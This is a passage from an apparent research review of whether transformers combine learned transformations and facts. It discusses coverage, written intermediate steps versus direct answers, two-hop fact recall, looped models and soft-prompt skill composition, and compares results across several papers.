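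Step-by-step models were also much weaker on chains of a different length. A model trained on chains of six did well on neighbouring lengths but worse on shorter chains further from six. The researchers filled the empty places in shorter chains with identity steps, which changes how often each transformation appears in each position. Divergence from the training data therefore rises with the difference in length, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

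Equivalences also affected the written steps. On string functions, step-by-step models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate result but still reached the right final answer. On bijections, which offer no such alternative routes to the answer, accuracy was identical for final answers and full chains.

### Two checks on pretrained models

All of these models started without any knowledge of language. Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained model from Google, on the six string functions. As with the other models, its accuracy rose with the share of equivalences and stayed low when the training and test sets had no classes in common. Pretraining on text evidently did not give it a general ability to combine these functions in a direct answer.

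The other check used Llama 3 8B and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, each with several human-written solutions. The model had to predict a program's output. Two correct solutions to the same problem compute the same function, even if one uses a loop and the other a library call. The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. For some of the problems, they put four solutions into the fine-tuning data and tested the model on solutions it had not seen.

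Accuracy on the nine problems improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included solutions to five or all nine of them. When it included none, the model did only slightly better than before fine-tuning. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model wasn't just recognising names.

This shows that practice on a function can help with a new program for the same function, but it is weaker evidence about composition. Real programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and Pruthi and colleagues could not control these differences. They do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. Performance also improved on a few problems even though training included none of their solutions, possibly because these problems resembled others. Fine-tuning did not teach the individual operations in these programs separately, so the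 test sets don't consist of held-out combinations in the sense used for the grammar experiment.

### An earlier explosion of capabilities

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) report some of the most encouraging results on recombination. They trained small transformers from scratch on chains with five positions. Each position could hold one of four bijections specific to that position or an identity step, which gave 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. Step-by-step models trained on only 30 to 100 of these chains could carry out almost all of them.

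A model trained only on chains with at most one real transformation, and identity steps everywhere else, did not learn to compose the bijections, even with written intermediate results. It needed some examples of combinations, but not many.

These results also show the effect of coverage, though they predate Pruthi and colleagues' measure of it. Models that had seen each bijection in only one position did not generalise to chains with bijections in other positions. If any of the 20 bijections or the identity can go in any position, there are about 4.1 million possible chains. Adding 100 chains with displaced bijections to the training data helped, but accuracy still fell as chains had more displaced bijections or more non-identity steps.

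Ramesh and colleagues found that direct models failed on new chains of bijections even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 chains. The accuracy they reported was still above zero, while Pruthi and colleagues found exactly zero in their own experiment. Pruthi and colleagues give two likely reasons for the difference: Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over trained and untrained chains, and their identity steps may have made some untrained chains equivalent to trained ones.

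The averaging could explain a lot, because a model that had memorised 2,000 chains and failed completely on the other 1,125 would average 64%. Ramesh and colleagues also scored each symbol separately instead of requiring the whole string to be right, so guessing among the ten possible symbols would give 10%. The identity steps are a less convincing explanation here. Each position has different bijections, so moving an identity step changes which bijections the chain contains. Identity steps create duplicates in another set-up in the same paper, where all positions share the same four bijections and only 1,365 of the 3,125 chains are distinct.

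One of the 2023 results is hard to reconcile with the claim that direct models succeed only through equivalences. Ramesh and colleagues trained a direct model on chains of two that paired a bijection with a permutation, which rearranges the positions of the symbols. There were 25 of each, making 625 combinations, and after training on 250 the model could do all 625. Yet each combination computes a different function, because changing the permutation cannot make up for a difference in how the symbols are replaced. Some combinations give the same output on strings with repeated symbols, but these partial overlaps seem too weak to explain the model's success.

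Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this case is easier because bijections change which symbols appear and permutations change where they appear. They also point out that a direct model must perform both steps in a single pass. To apply F and G in either order, it may need copies of both operations at several depths. A bijection and a permutation give the same result in either order, so one copy of each would be enough. Direct models can therefore produce functions they have never seen when the parts are independent enough. The zero on bijections may reflect how much those transformations interfere with one another in a single pass.

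### Three training combinations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reports much worse results for step-by-step models. It tests the two transformations from the APPL example, "rotate" (APPL to NCCY) and "shift" (NCCY to CCYN), at four levels of novelty. The percentages are the share of cases in which the whole written answer matches exactly.

| Test | Example of training → test | Small model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
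|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same combination | rotate + rotate → rotate + rotate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known parts | the other three pairs → shift + shift | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One part unknown | rotate + rotate → rotate + shift | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All parts unknown | rotate + rotate → shift + shift | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers trained the small model from scratch and fine-tuned the two larger ones. Only the second row tests recombination, because in the last two rows the model has never learned "shift".

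The second row seems to contradict Pruthi and colleagues, whose step-by-step models were nearly perfect on held-out pairs. The difference can't be due to "shift" appearing in a position unseen in training, because the three training pairs are rotate + rotate, rotate + shift and shift + rotate, which include "shift" in both positions. If the pairs are equally common, "shift" fills each position in a third of the training examples and in all of the test examples. The position-wise divergence is then ln 3, about 1.1, which is noticeable but finite.

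The lack of variety is a better explanation. In this training data, "shift" is always followed by "rotate", so after a first shift the model can ignore the second label and still always be right. The small model's errors fit this explanation, since it wrote the correct intermediate result in 100% of cases but almost always got the last step wrong. In the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, training included 24 pairs of six transformations. Each transformation had four different successors on average, so a model had to read the second label to do well.

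Another difference is that shift + shift repeats a transformation, whereas Pruthi and colleagues never used the same one twice in a chain. An experiment that added transformations one at a time to the *Mirage* set-up, with and without repeats, could show how much of the conflict comes from each difference. Until then, the collapse is good evidence about training on three combinations but not about step-by-step models in general. The small model generalised quickly once the researchers added even a tiny amount of data with the unseen transformations (roughly 0.015%).

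The same paper contains a clear case of composition equivalence. Rotating letters ("rotate") and moving them ("shift") give the same final string in either order. Models trained only on rotate + shift got 100% of the final answers right on shift + rotate, but 0% of the intermediate results, because they carried out the steps in the trained order. After the researchers replaced "rotate" with a reversal of the string, which doesn't commute with "shift", accuracy on the untrained order fell to 0% for the final answers too. Coverage in this test was also the worst possible, because neither transformation had appeared in its new position during training.

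*Mirage* explains all of these failures by the distance between training and test data, and proves an upper limit on test error that grows with that distance. But the distance is at its maximum whenever none of the test combinations appear in training. The limit is then larger than the greatest possible error, so it can't predict which held-out combinations a model will get right. To predict that, a measure has to look at the parts of the combinations, as coverage does.

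### Coverage in the grammar experiment

Chen and colleagues describe a design that trains on A(B(s)) and B(C(s)) and tests on A(C(s)). The pairing of A and C is new, but the design has good position coverage because C comes first and A comes second in both training and test.

The actual pairs appear to be different. If the held-out ones are extraposition plus passive 1 and raising 3 plus passive 3, as the letters and scores suggest, these six remain for training:

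- raising 1, then extraposition
- raising 1, then passive 1
- raising 3, then a question
- passive 2, then a question
- passive 3, then a question
- V-movement, then a question

In the training pairs, extraposition never comes first and passive 3 never comes second. Each held-out pair therefore puts one transformation in a position it never has in the training pairs.

| Transformation | Place in training pairs | Place in held-out pairs |
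|---|---|---|
| Extraposition | second only | first |
| Passive 1 | second only | second |
| Raising 3 | first only | first |
| Passive 3 | first only | second |

The shift is infinite by the position-wise measure, so the drop in exact match from trained to held-out pairs may come partly from unfamiliar positions as well as from new pairings.

This conclusion is weaker for extraposition, because the model was also trained on examples of extraposition alone. Those examples apply it to ordinary sentences, as does a pair in which it comes first. The model wasn't trained to apply another transformation afterwards. The gap is bigger for passive 3, because the model was never trained to apply it to the output of another transformation. However, passive 1 has the same printed pattern and does follow raising 1 in training, so a model that treated the two passives as one operation would have had some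 relevant training.

That similarity also means one of the held-out pairs may not compute a new function. In the printed example of raising 3 plus passive 3, the reversed first step does what raising 1 does, and an ordinary passive follows. Judging by the patterns, this is the same function as raising 1 plus passive 1, which is one of the training pairs. The equivalence probably didn't help much, since the labels are different and the model was trained on only one equivalent pair. In the experiment with bijections and identity steps, direct models needed four or five equivalents.

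Chen and colleagues could have run a better test with the same eight pairs by holding out raising 1 plus passive 1 and raising 3 plus question formation. These are the only two pairs whose transformations would all still appear in the right position in another training pair. Raising 3 plus question formation would be the cleaner choice, because training would still include the likely equivalent of raising 1 plus passive 1. If accuracy on raising 3 plus question formation stayed close to zero, unfamiliar positions could not explain the failure.

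### Variety can make up for a missing position

Models can sometimes handle a familiar word in a position where they never saw it in training. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, trained small networks to translate commands such as "squat twice and crawl opposite left" into sequences of actions. One verb, such as "jump", never appeared before "and" in training but always did in the test. For commands with "after", the two sides were swapped. The researchers then varied the mix of verbs on the other side of "and".

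They measured how unpredictable the verb was by the entropy of this mix, −Σ p log₂ p. The entropy is 0 bits if the verb is always "jump" and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common. Accuracy rose with entropy in all three standard architectures they tested. At 2 bits, a transformer scored close to 100% when all eight verbs appeared but "jump" was more common than the rest, and about 80% when only four verbs appeared, equally often. At 1 bit, all three architectures did poorly. Neither doubling the number of different training examples from 3,000 to 6,000 nor using larger models made much difference.

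So which combinations occur in training matters, and so does how evenly they occur. A transformer trained on many verbs in a slot seems to learn that the slot takes any verb, including one that never appeared there in training. The grammar experiment had little variety of this kind. In four of its six training pairs, the second transformation forms a question, and the entropy of the second transformation is about 1.25 bits, compared with 3.3 bits if all ten transformations were equally common. The verb and grammar experiments are only loosely comparable, because verbs in a command are much more alike than grammatical rules, and Wold and colleagues used models with fewer than 5 million parameters.

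*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter account of what training data can support, which an earlier version of the paper called the coverage principle. Its models receive three tokens and have to compute f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where both functions are random tables. If two different pairs (x₁, x₂) lead to the same intermediate value, they also give the same final output with every x₃. A learner can discover that the pairs are equivalent from examples in which they share an x₃, and then substitute one for the other.

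Coverage in this sense is the set of all inputs that a learner can reach from the training examples through such substitutions. Accuracy on inputs outside this set stayed at chance (2% with 50 tokens) however long the training lasted. Models did better on covered inputs when there was more evidence for the substitution. Chang and colleagues prove that the data needed to cover everything grows roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of tokens and k is the number of shared contexts a learner needs before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which means that doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The exponent hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

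Written intermediate results made the models more efficient. For three-step tasks, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. They helped less when an input affected the result both directly and through the intermediate value. Models then tended to represent the same intermediate value differently depending on that input, and did not generalise perfectly even with written steps.

Pruthi and colleagues distinguish the work of Chang and colleagues from their own topic because it tests new inputs to a fixed task, not new sequences of transformations. But a chain of two transformations has the same form as that task if x₁ is the first label, x₂ the sentence and x₃ the second label. To get from the muffin sentence to the passive question purely by substitution, a learner would need another label and sentence that also produce "The muffin was taken away by the baker". That would almost never occur in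 a few thousand varied examples. A model that succeeds on new sentences must therefore be using something else, such as the fact that forming a question works the same way in every sentence. Chang and colleagues deliberately remove such regularities by using random tables, and they list the reuse of one operation in different places as a separate way to generalise. Their limit therefore applies to learners that only substitute, and is less informative about grammar, where the rules are regular.

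### Does coverage define away the hard cases?

Someone who understands "the baker sees the teacher" also understands "the teacher sees the baker", even if they have never heard "teacher" as a subject. If a fair test requires every part to have already appeared in every position, it leaves out this ability, which makes human language so flexible. Robert Hadley drew a similar distinction in 1994, which Wold and colleagues adopt. A system has weak systematicity if it needs to see every part in every permitted position, and strong systematicity if it can use a part in a position where it has never seen it.

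Well-covered tests can still be hard, though the objection is right about what good coverage leaves out. Direct models scored 0% on held-out chains of bijections even though training included a random 80% of the chains. Poor coverage can't explain that failure, which makes it more informative. The step-by-step models succeeded on a well-covered test, but such success supports only the weaker kind of systematicity.

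The objection about poor coverage applies only when the training data doesn't determine the answer. If "and" were the only conjunction and "jump" always followed it, no learner could tell which word contributed which part of the meaning. Wold and colleagues therefore always use two conjunctions. With two, the training data is sufficient even in the hardest version of their task for a learner that treats all verbs alike. A network designed to do so found the solution at every level of entropy. The standard networks failed on the hardest version because they lacked this assumption.

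The held-out grammar pairs are mostly of this second type. Thousands of single examples show what each label means, and the training pairs show that the labels apply in order. A person who had studied the data could try applying extraposition first, even without having seen it in that position, though this reasoning doesn't cover the reversed examples of raising 3. Llama's poor score is still evidence against strong systematicity, but it leaves open whether the model has the weaker kind.

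This is a reason to measure coverage and report accuracy at several levels of it, including low ones. Wold and colleagues do this, using entropy as the measure. A learner that fully recombined its parts by rule would score about the same at every level. Their network with the built-in assumption did, but the accuracy of the standard networks dropped steeply as the variety in training decreased.

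## Combining steps with and without written intermediate results

In the experiments on random bijections, direct models got none of the held-out chains right, while step-by-step models got nearly all of them right. Both were trained on the same chains, so coverage can't explain the difference. Much of it comes from how a transformer computes its next token.

Most research on the subject uses facts instead of operations on text. For example, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two lookups, first from Russ to his spouse, Hay, and then from Hay to a city. The answer is birthplace(spouse(Russ)), which has the same form as B(A(s)), with Hay as the intermediate result.

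### One pass through the layers

A transformer produces each token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each token in the text so far has a vector of numbers, which every layer updates using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

To answer the question about Russ directly, the model must combine "Russ" and "spouse" into some internal representation of Hay in its lower layers, early enough that a remaining layer can supply the link between Hay and the city. If the model stores that link only in layer 10 and doesn't arrive at Hay until layer 20, it can no longer use it.

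The later layers must also be able to use the vector that represents Hay when it reaches them. When the model learns where Hay was born, the word "Hay" is in the text and enters the first layer as its usual input vector. The question about Russ doesn't contain that word, so the later layers receive a vector that the lower layers have built, which may not work as a key for looking up facts about Hay.

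However long the prompt is, a chain of dependent steps can pass through at most 32 layers, because each layer can use results from earlier tokens only if lower layers computed them.

Writing out the intermediate result avoids these problems. Once the model has produced "Hay", the word enters at the first layer like any other input text. The second lookup can then use all 32 layers, and it starts from the kind of input on which the model learned the fact.

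### Two invented facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses 693 invented chains that each link a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 of them, the fine-tuning data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Every question appeared in 30 wordings, which gave 68,580 training examples. The test used two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

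The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote down the spouse's name first. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability each model gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for a random city from the test set.

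In one of two further experiments aimed at removing particular obstacles, the researchers trained the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, so that they would be in the right order. This barely helped. The researchers already had reason to doubt that order was the whole problem. If facts were scattered at random through the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so direct accuracy should have been around 50% from the start.

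In the other experiment, an extra training signal pushed the vector in layer 10 towards the spouse's name. The vector came to represent the right spouse on training questions but not on new ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model could have completed the second lookup with the right intermediate result.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the form of the intermediate result causes the failure. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to build a vector that makes it output "Hay", while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The output and input vectors may have little in common.

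Direct answers did rise above chance when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. This isn't clear evidence of composition, because the model could learn to associate Russ with the city directly. Direct answers also rose above chance when the prompt contained the two facts, along with ten unrelated chains, but then the model can read both facts in the prompt and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

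The most informative success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Llama learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model got more than 99% of the new facts right, about 65% of the real ones and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, all without written steps. The product baseline would be about 64%, so the model combined the facts much less often than it could have. But the new facts were invented, so the model can't have memorised the answers to the two-hop questions.

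The title of the paper's first version called the failure "the two-hop curse" and stated without qualification that a model taught the steps from A to B and from B to C does not learn to get from A to C. The current version describes language models as "undeniably capable" of direct two-hop reasoning. The change was justified, since the experiment with real facts contradicts the general claim. The narrower finding, that models fail when fine-tuning supplies both facts separately, still stands.

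### How far facts resemble transformations

A relation such as "spouse" is a function, but a model has to learn it one entry at a time, because the fact that Russ is married to Hay gives no information about anyone else's marriage. Question formation works the same way on every sentence, so a model that has learned the rule can apply it to new sentences.

This changes which tests are hard. The fine-tuned models had been trained on 450 "spouse's city of birth" chains, and only the people in the test were new. For transformations, applying a known combination to a new input would be the mildest kind of novelty, and Pruthi and colleagues' small direct models did it well. For facts, a new input requires the model to use a stored fact that it has never used in a combination.

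If a model that answers directly has to apply the second operation in its later layers, it needs a usable copy of that operation there. When the operation is recalling facts, the model needs a later copy of every fact. A rule needs only one later copy, and every training pair in which the rule comes second helps to build it for all inputs. If a transformation never comes second in training, nothing in training would make it available in the later layers, which gives a mechanical reason for direct models to depend on position coverage.

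Transformations are harder in one respect, the length of the intermediate result. Balesni and colleagues chose names that are a single token long, so the intermediate result fits into one vector. The passive of a sentence is a series of tokens in a new order, and a direct model has to either represent all of it internally or find a way to produce the passive question without it.

### A second copy of each fact

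The idea that later layers need their own copy of a fact comes largely from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 2,000 made-up entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 facts as single statements, but the two-hop questions in it used only 95% of them.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new two-hop questions never exceeded 9.2%, even when they were about facts it had practised in other two-hop questions. Accuracy on questions about those practised facts approached 100% after roughly 50 times as much training, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. On questions about the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

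Wang and colleagues then swapped internal vectors between runs on different questions to see which swaps changed the answer. In the fully trained model, the lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the layers above looked up the second fact. Training stores a copy of a fact in these upper layers only if the fact appears as the second hop of some training question, and the remaining 5% of facts never did.

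The amount a model has to store can also explain the grokking. A model that memorises everything has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, while one that keeps two copies of the facts stores at most 80,000. Training slightly penalises large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much a model can store. Earlier work had found a limit of around 2 bits of factual information per parameter, so a model that has to learn every fact twice should run out of space sooner. If each of 10,000 people has 17 relations to other people, each relation takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and each person's 17 relations take 226 bits. Storing them twice takes 452 bits per person, and memorising the answer to each two-hop question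 separately takes about 3,840.

The researchers trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. The amount that models of different sizes could learn fitted the double-storage account best when they answered directly, and the single-storage account best when they wrote out intermediate results. Results on held-out questions were consistent with this. Models that answered directly could answer a new question only if other training questions had used its first fact as a first hop and its second fact as a second hop.

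The capacity argument depends on the 2-bit limit, but the study's own models reached only about 1.6 bits on single facts. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the intermediate entity from the internal vectors. The probes did not detect it, even in models whose behaviour fitted the double-storage account. "Each fact learned twice" therefore describes well what direct models can store and answer, but the study didn't locate the two copies.

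*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) supports the account with a simpler intervention. It removed certain facts from the second hop of all training questions but kept them in the data in other roles. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop, the earlier in training the model could use it that way.

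*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 design but separated the two positions. In the table below, "practised" facts are those that appear in two-hop training questions. The last column gives results for a looped model, which runs the same layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
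| Not practised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model eventually handled an unpractised first fact, which the smaller EleutherAI models could not do, but it never handled an unpractised second fact.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why learning a single fact doesn't prepare the upper layers to look up facts. The model finds the answer to a single-fact question by layer 5, and a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces the rest of the computation almost perfectly. The upper layers are therefore trained only to pass the answer to the output.

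They tested this by training only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, which they supplied as internal vectors instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on the two failing groups rose substantially. This is the strongest evidence here for the layer account, because the model improved when it was given what it lacked according to that account.

The pattern also holds for facts in ordinary English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For people who never appeared in a composed statement, the models got up to 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

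They then tried nine ways of enriching the pretraining data for the other people. The best raised accuracy to 83% on new questions about those people, but accuracy for people outside the composed data never exceeded 2%. Some of the mixtures also lowered single-fact recall, in one case to 38%. Even at 38% recall, the product baseline for two-hop questions would be about 14%, so forgetting can't explain the failure.

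When Karmim and colleagues used only composed statements that named the intermediate person, the models answered just 8% of direct questions correctly, no better than without those statements. With statements that left the person out, the models answered 62 to 79% correctly. Training on worked-out steps did not teach these models to do the steps silently. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the difference is large.

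### Running the same layers twice

After one pass, a looped model runs its internal vectors through the same layers again, so the second lookup can use everything the first could. This resembles writing out the intermediate result, except that the model produces no text.

Zhang and colleagues compared the vector for the intermediate entity with the vector the same entity has when it enters the model as a word. The cosine similarity between the two (where 1 means the same direction) was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. Looping also helped with real facts from Wikidata, a public database. A Llama-style looped model answered 74% of questions correctly when only the second fact was unpractised and 62% when both were.

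Other experiments with loops went less well. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), an ordinary looped transformer learned to answer two-hop questions directly, but its accuracy remained far from perfect, especially on facts that its two-hop training had not included. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models with shared layers that had already learned to compose facts and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first hop, but they failed when it was the second hop, even though they had formed the correct intermediate entity.

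The more successful experiment included its facts in the training data from the beginning, whereas He and colleagues added theirs to an already trained model. This may explain the different results, though the two models also differ in design. Either way, sharing layers did not guarantee that a fact learned in fine-tuning would be usable in both positions.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, went a step further and passed the intermediate entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the same vector that the written word would have. They tested the model on questions whose intermediate entities never occurred in a two-hop training question. When training counted only the final answer, two of three versions of the model answered almost all of these questions correctly. When the model was trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models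 are, accuracy rose and then fell. The second hop broke down while the model could still recall both facts. A model with a suitable architecture can evidently lose the ability to compose facts because of how it is trained.

### Why a real fact helps

These results may explain why Llama achieved 20% with Nadia and Scala. The invented fact always came first, which is the easier position for a new fact. The real fact came second, and Llama had probably used facts about Scala as second steps many times during pretraining.

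The intermediate entity was also real, which may have a separate effect. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports signs that pretrained models learn an "identity bridge", a link between an entity as an output and the same entity as an input. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such a link is necessary in a simplified model. Without training examples that map the intermediate entity to itself, that model's representations of the first and second entities stay unrelated and two-hop reasoning fails. Ordinary text often repeats real names, which could have a similar effect to those examples. A model sees far less repetition of the name of an invented spouse who appears in two kinds of fine-tuning question.

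The experiment with Scala can't distinguish between these explanations, because the second fact and the intermediate entity were both real. One could distinguish between them by fine-tuning a model on a new fact about a real entity, such as an invented mascot for Scala, and asking for the mascot of a real person's favourite language. He and colleagues' models failed with new second facts about familiar entities, which suggests that a familiar entity isn't enough. But those models were small and trained on symbols, so the result may not apply to Llama.

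### Looking for the intermediate result

A correct direct answer doesn't prove that the model went through the intermediate result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies this in pretrained models with 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). One task goes from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. Another goes from a word to its antonym and then to the antonym's Spanish translation, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico".

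They first measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of composed items that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single steps right. Llama 3 3B had a gap of 20 to 100%, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the gap fell from 72% for Llama 3 1B to 39% for Llama 3 405B, with no improvement between 70B and 405B. Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

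Part of this gap probably arises because models don't always infer the task correctly. The prompts gave ten input-output examples without explaining how each input was related to its output, so a model had to infer from a list of films and years that the years were the directors' birth years. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap persisted but shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

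The researchers looked for the intermediate result with a method called the logit lens. A language model multiplies its last layer's vector by an output matrix to get a score for each token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, which shows which tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. At each layer, the researchers recorded the reciprocal of the intermediate result's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.1 for tenth.

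On the antonym task, "authentic" typically became prominent in the middle layers before "auténtico" replaced it, but on the film task the director's name was not detectable. In Llama 3 3B, most items either clearly showed the intermediate result or clearly lacked it, with 82% having a peak score below 0.1 or of at least 0.5. Correct answers occurred both with and without a detectable intermediate result, and the strength of its trace was only weakly related to a task's accuracy (r² = 0.22). The intermediate result also appeared in many items that the model then got wrong.

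The geometry of the model's word vectors better predicted the route. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's representation approximately gives the representation of the final answer. On these tasks, the model tended to show no trace of the intermediate result, f(x) (r² = 0.65). It may have learned the whole composition as a single function, which would not help with a held-out combination. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the route through f(x) to generalise better but did not test this.

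An intermediate result may be present even when the logit lens finds no trace of it. The logit lens detects only information that the model stores in the same form as its output vocabulary, and the researchers searched only for the first token of each name. A model might represent Martin Scorsese without making "Martin" a likely next word. An alternative decoding method gave broadly similar traces but a weaker link to the geometry (r² = 0.30).

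A visible trace doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers took the vector that showed a word's antonym during a translation into German and inserted it into a run that was translating a different word's antonym into Spanish. The score for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score for the Spanish word for the inserted antonym rose by 0.20. The later layers must have used the inserted antonym to some extent, though the swap lowered the old answer's score more than it raised the new one's. Effects were smaller for two tasks about companies and their products.

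### Direct recall in larger models

Frontier models have become much better at direct recall over several steps. A typical test question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

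The prompts for Gemini and Opus included filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The extra tokens don't add layers, but they give the model more positions to compute at in parallel. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so the test forced the model to start its answer immediately and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could still have occurred, but it is unlikely to explain much of the results, given the limit of 20 tokens per answer and the failure on four hops.

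These scores are still far below what the models achieve when they can write out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first. It was also much better at direct answers that needed two independent facts. When asked to add an element's atomic number to the age at which someone died, it got 85% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 92%. This fits the layer account, since the two lookups can happen in parallel and neither depends on the other's result.

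Retrieving facts from the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly without written steps. Small models can struggle even when the prompt contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, then gave them three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When asked for Bob's birth year, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt brought their accuracy most of the way down to chance.

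There is less evidence for models released after Gemini 3 Pro. In *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 21% with direct answers and 41% with written reasoning, apparently by exact match. It isn't clear whether hidden reasoning was off for the direct answers, and the low score with reasoning suggests that the questions are hard in other ways too. Newer models may well do better than Gemini 3 Pro, but progress has not been steady, as Opus 4 beat its successor Opus 4.5 on the two-hop questions about pretrained facts.

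None of these scores shows that a frontier model could directly combine two facts it had learned separately in fine-tuning. A well-known fact appears in many contexts in the pretraining data, including some that use it as a second step, and the data may also contain some of the composed answers. A new fact usually appears in only a few kinds of sentence during fine-tuning. This difference mattered for Llama 3 8B, which scored about 20% when the second fact was real but stayed at chance when both facts were invented.

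Grammatical transformations fall between these cases. Llama's pretraining data already contained passives and questions, often in combination, so fine-tuning mainly had to attach new labels to them. A random table of letter substitutions is closer to the example of Russ and Hay's marriage, because fine-tuning has to supply the entire operation and any later copy of it.

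## Skills learned separately that fail together

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained every transformation into the same weights. Learning one transformation can change how the model performs another, so it is hard to tell whether the model failed to combine two skills or training damaged one of them. Soft prompts keep the skills separate. A soft prompt is a short block of vectors that enter the model's first layer alongside the vectors for the prompt's words, but don't represent any words themselves. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights, until the model performs the desired task on the text that follows them.

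*When Skills Fail to Compose* uses one block of 20 vectors for each skill. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a block holds 17,920 numbers, compared with about half a billion in the model itself. To combine two skills, the researchers put the two blocks one after the other in the prompt. The model and both blocks are unchanged from when each skill worked alone, so forgetting can't explain a failure. The prompt supplies the skills and their order, so the model doesn't have to plan anything.

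### One call against two

Six skills transform strings of digits, and six others edit short records containing a name, a city and a total. The digit models had already learned seven ordinary operations, such as sorting and reversing. The researchers trained each new digit skill alongside six of these, but never alongside another new skill. They trained the record edits only alongside a label that means "do nothing".

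The model again gets the string 26647378, with the instruction to shift left and then swap adjacent digits. Over two calls, it first returns 66473782 and then 66747328. In one call, both blocks come before 26647378 and the model has to produce 66747328 directly. Shifting alone would give 66473782, and swapping alone would give 62463787.

| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
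| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
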